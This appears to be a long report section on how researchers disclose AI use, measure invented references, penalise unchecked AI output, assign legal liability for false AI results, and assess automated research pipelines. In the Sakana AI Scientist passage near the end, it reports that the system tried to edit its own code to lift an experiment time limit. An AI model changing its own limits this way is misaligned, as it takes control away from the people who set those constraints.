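Yana Suchikova gives a sample disclosure in an interview, Pinter and Suchikova (2025), *Taxonomy of Delegation*. It lists code generation, data analysis and translation, all delegated "under full human oversight." A reader can't tell from it whether the AI ran a standard test or chose which test to run. The claim of oversight is the part most worth checking, but the sample gives no evidence for it. GAIDeT's creators acknowledge in Leiden Madtrics' *GAIDeT* that the scheme can't guarantee verification.

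*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) summarizes a proposal by Resnik and Hosseini on when to disclose AI use. Under the proposal, authors must disclose AI use that produces evidence, analysis or content affecting the conclusions, or that directly shapes the text. They may choose whether to disclose help with editing or finding references, and needn't mention incidental help such as suggested phrases. This would keep declarations short enough that people might read them.

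Authors can also disclose AI use well without any codes. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) present five results about Banach spaces (infinite-dimensional generalizations of ordinary space), with proofs that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro generated. They explain that four of the proofs were essentially correct as generated, apart from small errors, imprecise citations and steps that the model called "immediate" without justifying them. The fifth had the right structure but wasn't a complete proof until they reorganized it and filled in the missing arguments. They put the original outputs online so readers can check this account.

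### A disclosure for the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI published more about how it found its Navier–Stokes proof than most authors do about their own results, so the proof is a good test case for what a disclosure should contain. The table is an example disclosure based on the company's announcement of 8 September, with Tian and Narayanan's grades where they apply.

| Item | What OpenAI reported | Grade or gap |
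|---|---|---|
| Formulation | The official Millennium Prize problem, with versions A and B going to some groups of agents and C and D to others | F-0 |
| Solution | About 10,000 agents working at once in the successful group, able to run code and read a stored copy of the internet; a proof 88 hours after the first agents started | S-2 |
| Human direction | Staff moved agents over from other problems, gave them the new Euler proof, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups | No full prompts or times |
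| Reasoning | GPT-6 Astra formalized and verified the proof in Lean in another 17 hours | A-3 for the Lean proof |
| Calculations | Nothing on whether the proof depends on any | N blank |
| Exposition | Nothing on who wrote the paper | T blank |
| Computing | 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens | No cost in writing |

The A-3 grade belongs only to the Lean proof, because Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the written proof is a different argument.

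For all the problems it tried, OpenAI also reported totals of 4.9 million messages and about 300 billion output tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word). Navier–Stokes accounted for 2.7 million of the messages (55%) and 130 billion of the tokens (about 43%).

Neither percentage is a success rate. The Navier–Stokes share presumably includes many dead ends, and some of the other work succeeded, since nearly 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the six Millennium Prize problems that were open on 1 September. It also tried "a few other high-impact problems" and a set of easier ones, but named only the Euler problem. To calculate a success rate, readers would need a list of the problems it tried and the result for each.

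The most important omission is the identity of the model, which OpenAI described only as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The model was still in training, and OpenAI replaced it with a further-trained version partway through the effort. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the run, and OpenAI could do so only if it kept both versions.

OpenAI also left out most of what went wrong. Its proof settles versions C and D, so a mathematician working on version A, where there is no force, would want to know what the agents on that version tried and where they got stuck. The announcement doesn't include the prompts either. The follow-up prompts matter most because they carried ideas from one group of agents to another. According to Axios, executives gave the cost only on a call with reporters, and only as "millions of dollars". Readers also couldn't find out what the model had absorbed from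 other people's unpublished drafts, and that question became part of the dispute over credit.

Anyone can rerun the Lean proof, so these gaps don't cast doubt on the theorem. But they are serious given OpenAI's stated goal of reporting on the progress of its models, because readers can't judge how capable a model is without knowing how often it failed and how much people steered it.

Publishing the full record wouldn't solve this by itself. 130 billion tokens would fill nearly a million books of about 100,000 words each. A few pages would be more useful, and they should include the dated first prompts, every later human intervention, and the outcome for each problem.

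### How often authors disclose

Most journals already require disclosure, and hardly any authors comply. The largest study, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. It found that 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy. It also estimated the amount of AI-written text in 5.2 million papers, mainly from abstracts, and found that this rose just as fast in journals with policies as in those without.

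He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate was rising, but it was only 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. They estimated that in that quarter, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Two-thirds of the disclosures were in journals with AI policies, but such journals made up about 70% of the total, so the policies don't seem to have made authors much more open.

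The ratio of 40 to 1 is rough. The method estimates AI use across large groups of papers, and it can mistake formulaic prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI text. It also can't distinguish sentences polished by AI from sentences generated by it, so some authors who disclosed nothing may have had nothing important to disclose. Some policies were probably too new to have had much effect. But even if the estimate of AI use were ten times too high, only one user in four would have disclosed it.

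Other studies also found that AI is used more often than it is disclosed. Caparelli Piochi lists an analysis of 950,000 papers from 2023 and 2024, mostly in computer science, which put AI use at 9% to 16% and disclosure below 3%. In a 2023 survey of 416 researchers, 37% had used AI on manuscripts and 14% reported disclosing it. These numbers are old and mostly concern help with writing, so they are weak evidence of how many mathematicians now disclose that a model found their proof.

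Some researchers don't disclose their AI use even though they aren't trying to hide it. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a survey of 777 researchers which suggests that some don't disclose because they consider their use appropriate or because using AI has become normal. Clearer rules could change these researchers' behavior, but would have less effect on those who don't disclose because they expect to be punished for disclosing.

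### Does disclosure lower trust?

Some evidence supports those authors. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in every one people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and that clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Adding that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed the output, didn't help.

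In the abstract of *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop in trust to a feeling that using AI isn't legitimate. The drop was smaller among people who like technology and think AI is accurate, but it didn't disappear. It was about the same whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and larger when somebody else exposed the AI use.

Grading students and designing for clients differ from submitting proofs, and the studies closer to research have more mixed results. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which disclosing AI help lowered the average rating of manuscripts and made evaluators disagree more. Both effects were strongest when AI had generated content and weaker when it had done minor editing. But in *Man vs. machine*, an experiment with research blog posts in eleven countries, readers who knew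 that AI had written a text didn't distrust it. Another experiment, cited in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found that readers of abstracts with no disclosure speculated about where the text came from, and that disclosure resolved their suspicions and raised trust.

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) is the most relevant test, although its reviewers were AI systems. The researchers took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a leading machine-learning conference, changed only the section on AI use, and had six AI reviewers rate the versions. Disclosing that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any reviewer's ratings. Three of the six gave significantly lower ratings when the statement credited an AI research agent, and all six gave lower ratings on average when it said AI had done everything. The researchers tried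 only one wording for each level of AI use, so different wording might change the result.

These studies suggest that authors risk little by disclosing routine help with a paper, but a good deal by disclosing that AI did the main work. Readers may also judge the person more than the paper. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study by Rae in which people who learned that a text's creator had used AI trusted the text just as much, but thought the creator less qualified and less hard-working. If so, authors who disclose AI use mainly lose credit, while their results seem just as reliable to readers.

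### The penalty for honesty

Brett Wick, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, calls this burden *The Disclosure Tax*. Some of his colleagues use AI daily and recommend it to others, yet hesitate to mention it in a paper. They gain almost nothing by disclosing and risk a hostile referee, or a reader who takes "AI-assisted" to mean "AI-generated". Wick considers their silence a rational response to the incentives. If everyone disclosed, it would be as routine as citing a software package, but whoever goes first takes the greatest risk, so each author waits for the others. He fears that a scandal will eventually set the norm.

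Schilke and Reimann found that exposure is worse for authors than disclosure, but this gives them a reason to disclose only if they are likely enough to be caught. Suppose disclosing does damage *d* to an author's reputation, being exposed does damage *e*, and the chance of exposure is *p*. Silence does less damage on average whenever *pe* < *d*. If exposure does four times as much damage as disclosure, a purely self-interested author will stay silent unless the chance of being caught is above one in four. He and Bu's figures suggest that the chance is far lower.

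Acuaviva and Acuaviva fear that early-career researchers will feel this pressure most, because two or three results can decide whether they get a job. They add that mathematicians who expect to lose credit for AI-assisted results may keep their best ideas away from AI, leaving important problems unsolved for longer than necessary. They want mathematicians to require disclosure of how a theorem was found, but to judge it by its content and proof.

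That is a good rule for a journal, which decides whether a paper is worth publishing. It works less well for a hiring committee, which uses the theorem as evidence of what a person can do. An applicant whose model found the proof from one prompt should get less credit for it. But committees may unfairly treat applicants who disclose using AI as if they had done none of the work, even when they did most of it, while applicants who don't disclose it get credit for work that a model did.

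### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask every author the same questions, including those who used no AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that voluntary disclosure can't produce a workable standard, citing the economist George Akerlof's analysis of used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer a price based on average quality, so owners of good cars withdraw and the average quality falls. Similarly, if disclosure brings only suspicion, careful authors have little reason to disclose. A requirement wouldn't remove the suspicion, but it would spread it more evenly, and an author who wanted to hide AI use would have to lie in answer to a direct question.

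Mandatory disclosure is hard to enforce. According to Glessmer (2025), Schilke and Reimann advise organizations to make disclosure either voluntary, or mandatory and enforced, perhaps with AI detectors. Glessmer rightly calls the detectors questionable. They can wrongly flag people who write in English as a second language, and Mirończuk cites a warning that researchers may make their prose blander to avoid being mistaken for a machine. Detectors also examine only the wording, so they would miss a proof that a model found and a person wrote up.

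More precise statements would help honest authors directly. Wick suggests a plain acknowledgment when AI helped with typesetting, literature searches or checking a computation, and a separate, specific sentence only if it helped shape the proof. Schilke and Reimann found that gentler wording didn't prevent a loss of trust, but the ICLR experiment suggests that reviewers of research distinguish ordinary help from full automation. Even if precise statements don't restore trust, they let a referee concentrate on the parts that AI produced.

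A journal could also have referees judge the result before they learn how the authors found it. This would protect authors from prejudice, but referees would lose useful information. A referee who knows that a model wrote the proof will check the citations and any step described as "immediate" more carefully. It would probably be better to give referees the full statement and tell them what they may use it for.

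Some people want journals to collect the prompts as well. Suchikova objects that a project can involve hundreds of prompts, that they won't reproduce the same output once the model changes, and that they often contain confidential or unpublished material. Those are good reasons not to publish every log, but they give researchers little reason not to keep the logs. *Natural Products in Hashimoto's Thyroiditis* offers its logs to the journal on request, which protects confidential material and still lets an editor investigate a complaint.

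It is too early to say whether structured forms such as GAIDeT get more people to disclose AI use. *Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Publication*, a literature review, leaves that question to further research.

### What disclosure can't do

Even a complete and honest disclosure doesn't show that anyone understands the result. Mirończuk argues that authors also need "authorial warrant", the ability to understand, justify and defend the particular claims they contribute. They need it when a model's output shapes what a paper claims or how it supports the claim. Using a model to collect possible references is routine if the author then assesses each source, but an author who lets the model decide which sources count has handed over part of the judgment. A form with "literature review" ticked would look the same in both cases.

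The Leiden Madtrics post *Why AI transparency is not enough* criticizes GAIDeT more broadly, arguing that a standard declaration lets researchers appear responsible without explaining why they trust a system they can't inspect. A reply under the post describes GAIDeT as a way to record which tasks people delegated to AI, without judging whether they should have. That defense is fair as long as editors don't accept a completed form as evidence that someone checked the work.

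Mirończuk's standard is right for most research, where authors who can't defend a claim shouldn't make it. It is too strict for a formally verified theorem, as is López-Corona's. But few AI-generated results in other fields have anything like a Lean proof, and many in mathematics don't either.

Disclosing how AI was used helps others assess how a result was produced, but it doesn't verify the result. Dimitris Papailiopoulos's work on the deletion channel, a model of communication in which some transmitted bits vanish, is an example. In September 2026 he published bounds that determine the channel's capacity to within a hundredth of a bit. He disclosed which models he had used and said that agents had developed the arguments, written the paper and audited one another. He also said that he didn't fully understand the proof. These disclosures allowed Tian and Narayanan to grade nearly every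 stage of the work. They graded the reasoning A-0, which means that neither an expert nor a proof checker had gone through the whole argument.

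## Correcting errors, penalties and legal liability

Suppose a reader found a mistake in Papailiopoulos's argument. Other researchers would want the paper fixed or withdrawn so that nobody built on the mistake. Some colleagues might want a penalty for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand, while others would think his frank disclosure was enough. If a company had used the bounds in a product that failed, its customers might want compensation.

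Authors and editors correct the scholarly record. Universities, funders and repositories impose professional penalties, and courts decide who must pay for harm. These groups apply different tests, so a paper can be retracted even if its author did nothing wrong, and a careless author may never be sued.

### Correcting the record

Journals correct a mistake when the paper's main finding still holds, and retract a paper when readers should no longer rely on it. If an editor has credible doubts but can't yet resolve them, the journal can publish an expression of concern. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists typical reasons for doing so, such as an unfinished investigation or authors who can't immediately supply requested information.

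Under JAMS's *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions*, the editor has the final decision and may retract a paper even if every author disagrees. This matters for AI-generated papers because the authors may be unable to tell whether a critic is right. According to Library Learning Space (2025), COPE's 2025 guidelines also tell journals to retract work when they find misrepresentation, which includes undisclosed use of AI. Hardly any authors disclose AI help with writing, so applying that rule literally would force editors to retract many sound papers because AI was used to polish the prose. It makes more sense to retract only when the undisclosed use affects who did the work or whether readers can trust it.

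Journal editors have no power over results published outside journals. A preprint's author can post a new version or withdraw it, and a repository can remove a paper that breaks its rules. If a company publishes a proof on its own website, as OpenAI did with the attempted proofs in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), only the company can change the page. OpenAI's public history of corrections to the October manuscripts is good practice but voluntary. A company that publishes many proofs should let an outsider, such as an editor appointed by a mathematical society, attach warnings to them without the company's permission.

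A proof that nobody understands is harder to correct. A counterexample shows that the theorem is false, but if someone finds a gap in the argument, the theorem may still be true. An author who understands the proof can often tell quickly whether the gap is fatal. Someone who only prompted a model will probably send the objection to the model and post whatever repair comes back, which may be no more reliable than the original. The repaired proof needs a fresh check from beginning to end, and until then the paper should carry something like an expression of concern.

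Errors are easier to trace in formal proofs than in ordinary papers. If a definition turns out to be wrong, software can list every later theorem in the library that depends on it. For ordinary papers, a list of citations doesn't show which authors relied on the result and which only mentioned it.

Even simple errors usually stay in the literature. Anyone can look up a suspicious reference in a few minutes, while checking a suspicious lemma may take weeks. Yet Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led an audit of invented references in biomedical papers, told ThePrint that 98.4% of the 2,810 papers his team flagged remained uncorrected, which means journals had acted on only about 45.

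### How common invented references are

Invented references, which cite works that don't exist, are among the few AI errors that outsiders can count, so they have become the usual measure of how carelessly people use AI in research.

The most quoted figures on invented references come from *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), an audit in *The Lancet* of 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

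The team scanned the Open Access subset of PubMed Central, an archive of full texts, but news reports disagree about which papers were included. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes them as papers indexed in PubMed, a much larger catalog of about 37 million records.

The system compared each reference with the record for its PubMed number, then searched four databases for any title that didn't match. About 91% of the references it flagged as invented really were invented. The team didn't estimate how many invented references the system missed. It probably missed many, because it skipped the 23% of references that had no PubMed number, and a paper that doesn't exist has no number of its own.

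Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They tried to match the titles of 111 million references to large databases, and used the rise in unmatched titles since the arrival of ChatGPT to estimate how many were invented. By August 2025, the estimate was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly serves the social sciences and law.

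These are shares of references, while the one in 277 is a share of papers. Topaz's figure for late 2025 converts to about 0.013% of the references his team checked, roughly a twentieth of Zhao's estimate for PubMed Central. Most of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz's team left out. Zhao's method has a different weakness. It estimates how many references are invented but doesn't identify them. For arXiv, the estimate works out to about one reference in 256.

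### arXiv's one-year ban

In a May 2026 post on X, reproduced by FlowingData, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a standard penalty for unchecked AI output. arXiv will ban authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they never checked what a language model wrote for them. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv.

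Dietterich's two main examples of such evidence were invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make changes or a reminder to fill in a table with real numbers from the experiments. He wrote that authors are responsible for errors, but he reserved the ban for proof that they hadn't checked the output. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) made the rule sound broader, as if any AI-written error could trigger a ban.

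Software flags suspicious papers, and readers can file complaints. The Next Web reported that a section chair has to confirm the moderators' evidence before arXiv imposes a ban, and that authors can appeal. In July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave CERN Courier (2026) a more lenient account of what follows the one-year ban. Authors can ask for reinstatement, and arXiv will require peer-reviewed work only "in a number of cases". It typically drops this requirement after three peer-reviewed papers.

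arXiv usually holds all coauthors jointly responsible, so someone who never touched the bibliography can be banned for it. Sigurðsson made an exception for people listed without their consent. If the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave it to the collaboration to find and punish whoever posted it without clearance. Joint responsibility seems fair for invented references, since any coauthor can look one up. It would be much less fair for a false lemma that only one member of the team was qualified to judge, but the ban doesn't cover that kind of mistake.

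Some researchers think a year is too long for a first offense. Dietterich argues that nothing in a paper is trustworthy if its authors skipped such simple checks. That is a good reason to reject the paper, but a weaker one for banning someone over a single bad reference among sixty. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references are spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few. Last authors on the arXiv papers with invented references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable papers. Newcomers will therefore receive many of the bans and find it hardest to meet the peer-review condition.

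That condition may not filter out much. Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

The rule is also hard to enforce. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that thousands of offending manuscripts a year would mean thousands of decisions, plus appeals. If arXiv punishes only a few offenders, other authors have little reason to be careful. Before the ban, an estimated 78.8% of invented references in arXiv submissions got past its moderators.

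Software can't replace human checking of references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of which had serious problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged the fewest good references, 20, but missed 15 of the bad ones. Evidence from these tools is far from conclusive, so a person has to look up each flagged reference before anyone is banned.

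Natalie Khalil, who runs a company that uses AI to help with peer review, objected that banned researchers will post their work elsewhere. Dietterich told Nature that this doesn't justify letting them post it on arXiv. He is right, though Khalil's point means the ban protects arXiv more than the literature as a whole. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed the ban as a measure against paper mills, companies that sell authorship of papers. She said research has plenty of rules but few ways to enforce them.

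On balance the rule seems worthwhile, because the evidence of a violation is easy to explain and authors can avoid the penalty with an hour's work. But it does very little about false AI-generated theorems, because arXiv has no grounds to ban anyone for a wrong proof if the references are real and the chatbot's remarks have been removed.

### When carelessness becomes misconduct

A finding of research misconduct is more serious than a ban from a repository. In the United States, the basic definition comes from the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Federal Policy on Research Misconduct* (2000). It covers three kinds of behavior:

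- **Fabrication** means making up data or results, then recording or reporting them.
- **Falsification** means tampering with the research, or changing or leaving out data or results, so that the record misrepresents what happened.
- **Plagiarism** means taking someone else's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit.

Honest error is not research misconduct. To find misconduct, an institution must show that the behavior departed significantly from the accepted practices of the research community, that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that the allegation is more likely true than not. Federal agencies can then bar the person from funding or require supervision of their work.

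The policy covers mathematics, but only when the research is federally funded or part of a request for federal funds. That requirement alone would probably exclude the complaint about missing citations in "Ten advances", since OpenAI appears to have paid for the work with its own money.

Suppose a federally funded biologist publishes a paper that a model wrote, without reading it, and the paper contains a table of measurements that nobody made. Reporting the table looks like fabrication, and publishing a paper unread is a clear departure from accepted practice. But the biologist didn't know about the table or intend to invent data, so the case depends on whether the biologist was reckless. The rules for biomedical and behavioral research in the Federal Register (2024) define recklessness as "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism."

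Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, think that failing to check a model's output is enough for misconduct. They argue that everyone knows these models invent things, so a researcher who doesn't check is indifferent to the risk. Two months later, the Office of Research Integrity's nonbinding guidance, *State of Mind* (2026), set a more demanding test. It requires showing that the researcher knew of a risk in the particular circumstances, not only that they should have taken more care.

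Few researchers in 2026 could convincingly claim never to have heard that chatbots make things up. But the biologist might sincerely say that a newer model with web access was supposed to have solved the problem. An investigator would look for evidence that the biologist knew otherwise, such as a coauthor's warning or an earlier paper with the same fault. Without such evidence, the biologist might escape a misconduct finding despite having been extremely careless.

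A false lemma is harder to treat as misconduct than an invented table. Mathematicians publish wrong proofs in good faith, and calling every wrong AI proof a "made-up result" would stretch the definition considerably. The case for misconduct would be stronger if the author claimed to have checked the proof and hadn't, because that misrepresents how the research was done. An author who warns that nobody has checked the proof admits to knowing the risk but is hardly indifferent to it, so disclosure offers some protection against a misconduct charge.

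Invented references usually don't count as fabrication, because a citation normally isn't data. Resnik and Hosseini make an exception for papers whose findings depend on the citations, such as a review that reports a drug reaction in five of 100 articles when those five don't exist. They concede this reading of the rules is new and perhaps radical, but it seems right for that example because the review's result is a count of articles.

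AI also makes it harder to distinguish honest error from misconduct. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) suggests asking whether most of the errors changed the data to fit the researcher's hypothesis. This is a reasonable test for a person, because accidental mistakes should fall both for and against the hypothesis. But a model asked to support a hypothesis may make nearly all its mistakes in the hypothesis's favor, even if the person using it did not intend to cheat.

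### Why authors rarely lose in court

Legal liability is an enforceable obligation to compensate someone for harm. The injured person usually claims negligence, and normally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. They do not have to prove intent or recklessness, so negligence seems to apply naturally to someone who publishes AI output without reading it.

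Authors usually escape liability because they owe no duty of care to their readers at large. In *Candler v Crane, Christmas & Co* (1951), the English judge Alfred Denning argued that a scientist who publishes general information, with no particular transaction in mind, should not be liable to every reader for a careless statement. He thought an expert who writes a report for a particular transaction, however, should take care toward the people who will rely on it. Denning was outvoted, but later English courts largely adopted his view. The worry is that if authors were liable to everyone who read their work, one mistake could cost them a ruinous amount, and people would become afraid to publish.

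American courts also consider free speech. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms needed liver transplants after eating them. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

The same court treated aeronautical charts differently, as technical tools like a compass. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), it upheld a verdict against the chart maker Jeppesen after a crash, although the error came from a government landing procedure that Jeppesen had turned into a chart. Someone who builds a false result into a tool can therefore be liable even when someone else made the original error.

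Blaming the AI is unlikely to help an author avoid liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. A company owes its customers a duty that an author doesn't owe to the public, but if a court did find that an author had a duty, it would probably reject the same defense.

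### Is a false result a defective product?

Under European Union product liability law, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective products, however careful the manufacturer was. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. Its preamble mentions AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers.

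A research paper is still almost certainly not a product. The leading case is the Court of Justice's 2021 *Krone* judgment (C-65/20). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes. A reader kept it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the advice was a service and was unrelated to the qualities of the printed paper. The ruling applied the old directive, but the new one's preamble similarly states that information is not a product.

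It is less clear whether the model that produced a false result could be defective. The newspaper's advice was separate from the paper it was printed on, but producing answers is what a language model is for. A model that regularly gives dangerous answers could reasonably be called unsafe software. But each answer is information, and developers warn users that some will be wrong, which lowers the level of safety people are entitled to expect. The claim that a model is defective seems strongest where software acts directly on an answer, such as by setting the dose on an insulin pump. It is much weaker for a theorem, because people decide whether to believe it and what to do with it.

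The directive also allows only individuals to claim, and only for injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. A business that loses money because it trusted a false theorem can't recover its losses under the directive, and would have to claim under a contract or national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

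### What the contracts provide

AI companies' contracts put most of the responsibility for output on the user. In its 2025 terms for consumers, OpenAI required users to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. It also capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic likewise told consumers not to rely on output without independently confirming it. Both companies promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims, but did not offer similar protection against the consequences of a false answer.

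These terms bind only the people who accept them, so they don't bind a stranger injured by a false result. The new directive also doesn't let a manufacturer use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. Nor do the terms apply to readers of OpenAI's own mathematical papers. OpenAI publishes those papers and has publicly taken responsibility for the correctness of their results. That is a scholarly commitment to answer for errors, but probably not a commitment to pay for the harm they cause.

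A contract can also help the recipient of faulty work. In 2025 Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the Australian government on an automated system for penalizing welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist and attributed an invented quotation to a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, which disclosed that the team had used a GPT-4o model. It also agreed to repay the final installment of its fee. The government department said the report's recommendations hadn't changed.

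The refund came from an agreement, so it sets no precedent for courts, but it shows why commissioned work is riskier than a journal article. Deloitte had an identifiable client who had paid for a reliable report, which is the situation Denning had in mind when he argued for a duty of care.

### A false lemma in an engineering standard

Suppose a researcher asks a commercial AI model about steel plates with rows of holes. The model generates a lemma that the stress beside a hole never exceeds 3.2 times the average stress in the plate, but for some hole spacings it reaches 4 times the average. The researcher posts the proof on arXiv without checking it, discloses that a model found it, and includes only real references. A journal later publishes it.

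A standards committee then turns the lemma into a design formula. Even with the 20% safety margin the committee adds, the formula allows for a stress of only 3.84 times the average, which isn't quite enough. A manufacturer in the EU uses the formula for a prefabricated steel walkway. The walkway cracks, a pedestrian breaks a leg, and a nearby shop has to close for a month.

| Who | Could be asked to correct | Could be punished | Could be sued |
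|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The preprint and the article | Perhaps by the university, and by colleagues' loss of trust | Probably without success |
| Journal | The article, with or without the researcher's consent | By loss of reputation | Probably without success |
| AI company | The model, and any copy of the lemma it published itself | By loss of customers | Possibly, if a court treats the lemma as a defect in the software |
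| Standards committee | The formula, with an urgent warning to users | By the body that appointed it | Possibly, depending on the country |
| Manufacturer and its engineers | Every walkway built with the formula | By safety regulators or a licensing board | Yes, and this is the pedestrian's best claim |

The standards committee's correction is the most urgent, because engineers follow the standard and may never see the article. The committee should withdraw the formula as soon as it has credible evidence of an error, even if nobody has yet found where the proof fails.

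The researcher would probably avoid formal punishment. The paper has no invented references or chatbot remarks for arXiv to act on, and a false lemma looks more like an honest error than fabrication. The engineers could face closer scrutiny, since their profession expects them to use judgment as well as formulas. Following a recognized standard would be good evidence that they took care, but not always a complete defense.

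The pedestrian doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The walkway is a physical product that wasn't safe, so the manufacturer is liable under the directive unless it can prove one of a few defenses. One defense is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be difficult to prove if a competent check of the lemma would have revealed the mistake. The directive doesn't cover the shopkeeper's lost income, so any claim for it depends on national law.

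It is uncertain whether the manufacturer could recover anything from the standards committee. American courts have disagreed about whether standard-setters owe a duty even to people who are physically injured. In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000), a Washington State court held a swimming-pool trade association liable to a man paralyzed in a diving accident. In *Bailey v. Edward Hines Lumber* (1999), an Illinois court found that an association that published guidance on roof trusses owed no duty to workers hurt when trusses collapsed.

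The researcher's position would change if the committee had paid for the lemma. The researcher would then have known who was going to rely on it and for what purpose, and could owe the committee a duty to check it. Disclosing that a model found the proof would not remove that duty.

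## Judging a research process run largely by AI

The researcher with the false lemma about steel plates had only one proof to check. A research pipeline is the chain of steps from a question to a published claim. When AI carries out most of those steps, the pipeline can produce far more than anyone could read. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) generated 1,000 economics papers from January to April 2026, each estimating the effect of a policy such as a tax or a subsidy. They ran automated scans of the papers because skilled reviewers would have cost too much, but in September they hadn't finished analyzing the scans and still couldn't say how good the papers were.

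Economics has no equivalent of Lean. Software can rerun a calculation, but it can't verify that the data were suitable or that the tax caused the change. Anyone who wants to use such papers without reading them all has to judge the process that produced them.

### From idea to automated review

The best-known automated research system is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in August 2024. A language model proposes ideas for machine-learning research, rates how new and feasible they are, and searches a database of papers for earlier versions of them. A coding agent then edits a working program that people supplied, runs experiments, reads the results and plans the next round. The system writes the paper section by section and adds references. Finally, a language model reviews the paper and scores it as a conference referee would. Sakana put the cost at about $15 per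 paper.

In one early run, the experiments hit their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

The second version, from 2025, doesn't need the starting program. It tries several variants of an experiment, drops the ones that crash or do badly, and creates new variants of the most promising. Because the system selected the experiment in the finished paper this way, readers can't interpret it properly unless they know how many others the system tried.

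Sakana tested this version in real peer review, with the organizers' permission. Its staff picked three manuscripts from a larger number and submitted them to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One manuscript, on a plausible training method that hadn't helped, scored well enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed. The staff later found embarrassing citation errors, including one that credited a famous type of neural network to the wrong person, and judged that none of the three manuscripts was good enough for the main conference.

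This was an achievement for a machine in early 2025, but it is weak evidence that the process is reliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can produce many papers cheaply, submit them all and report only the acceptances. If a bad paper has a 20% chance of getting in by luck, someone who submits ten has an 89% chance of at least one acceptance. Sakana disclosed its two failures, so the objection applies more to companies that might copy the test.

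### Agents4Science

In October 2025, James Zou of Stanford and colleagues held an online conference, Agents4Science, which required every paper to have an AI system as its first author. AI systems also reviewed the submissions, and human experts assessed the leading ones. The conference accepted 48 of more than 300 submissions.

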